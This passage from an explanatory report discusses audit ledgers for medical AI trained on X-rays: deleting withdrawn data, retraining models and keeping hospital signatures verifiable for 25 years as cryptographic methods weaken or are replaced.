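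The vendor in the earlier example hid ten missed cancers by never recording them. Another vendor could record every case, then delete the missed cancers and claim that the patients had asked for it. Vendors should therefore have to enter the total score in the ledger on the day of the test. The total identifies nobody, so it can stay there however many cases are deleted. An ethics committee could also confirm each deletion request before the vendor acts on it.

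Researchers elsewhere may have downloaded the woman's X-ray before she withdrew. A hash can't delete their copies, but a ledger that records who received the dataset at least gives the hospital a list of people to contact about deleting them.

Deleting an X-ray doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it, and models sometimes memorise individual examples. Since December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has held that a trained model is not automatically anonymous, and that a developer who claims a model is anonymous must show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. Withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful. If the training was unlawful from the start, however, the authorities can order the developer to retrain or even delete the model.

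The surest way to remove an X-ray's influence is to retrain the model without it. Developers can reduce the work by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. They then need to retrain only one of the 20 models after a deletion, though the combined answers may be less accurate than a single model's. In either case the new version has a new hash, and any existing trial results apply to the old version. Retraining after every withdrawal would leave hospitals with a constantly changing tool that nobody had properly tested, so it makes more sense to collect withdrawals and leave those X-rays out of the next planned version.

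Deletion also limits what an auditor can check about the original training. Repeating the training requires the same data, and if one X-ray is missing, the new weights will not match the original ones. A zero-knowledge proof of training, where one is practical, still works if the developer made it before the deletion, because the auditor can check it without the X-rays.

### Signatures that have to last 25 years

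English hospitals normally keep a child's records until the patient's 25th birthday. A baby's X-ray from 2026 therefore needs a signature that people can still trust in 2051, and few signature methods have a 25-year track record.

A signature method fails if somebody finds a way to calculate private keys from public ones. A forger could then alter the baby's X-ray, sign it in the hospital's name and date it 2026. Nobody could tell the forged signature from a genuine one, so every old signature would lose its value as evidence, even if no one had forged anything.

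The remedy is to add a new timestamp before the old signing method fails. The hospital bundles the hash of the X-ray, the original signature and the old timestamps, and asks an outside service to timestamp the bundle with a newer method. The service has to be independent because a hospital that re-signed its own list could change the list first. In 2051, an investigator can see that the original signature already existed when forging one was still infeasible. With a Merkle tree, one new timestamp on the top value covers a million X-rays.

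Replacing a hash method takes more work. If people learn to make two files with the same hash, a new signature on the old top value is not enough. The hospital has to reread every file and calculate new hashes while the old ones are still reliable. The computing is quick, but the hospital must still have access to the files.

All members of a blockchain have to switch algorithms together. A hospital with outdated software might be unable to check new blocks, and on a public blockchain thousands of strangers may have to agree to the change. The operator of a transparency log can switch algorithms alone and let the monitors confirm that the entries stayed the same. The EDPB recommends an emergency plan for replacing algorithms in any blockchain that handles personal data.

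This became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. The statement names no algorithms, so a hospital can't tell from it whether its own signatures are affected.

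A hospital can still find out which cryptographic methods it depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of the government's most sensitive systems to list the cryptography they use, including digital signatures, and to make sure they can replace it. This advice also suits hospitals. The NSA warns that signature methods built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, which matters for the proposal that scanners should sign their images. A hospital may use a CT scanner for ten years or more, so before buying one it should ask whether the manufacturer can change the signature method later.

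Newer methods can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use, but it supports the conclusion of *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. A hospital could also sign each day's top value with two unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both.

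Signing old records again can preserve their value as evidence. But if a hospital has put encrypted X-rays on a blockchain, encrypting them again with a better method does not protect the copies that other people already have. The NSA reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.
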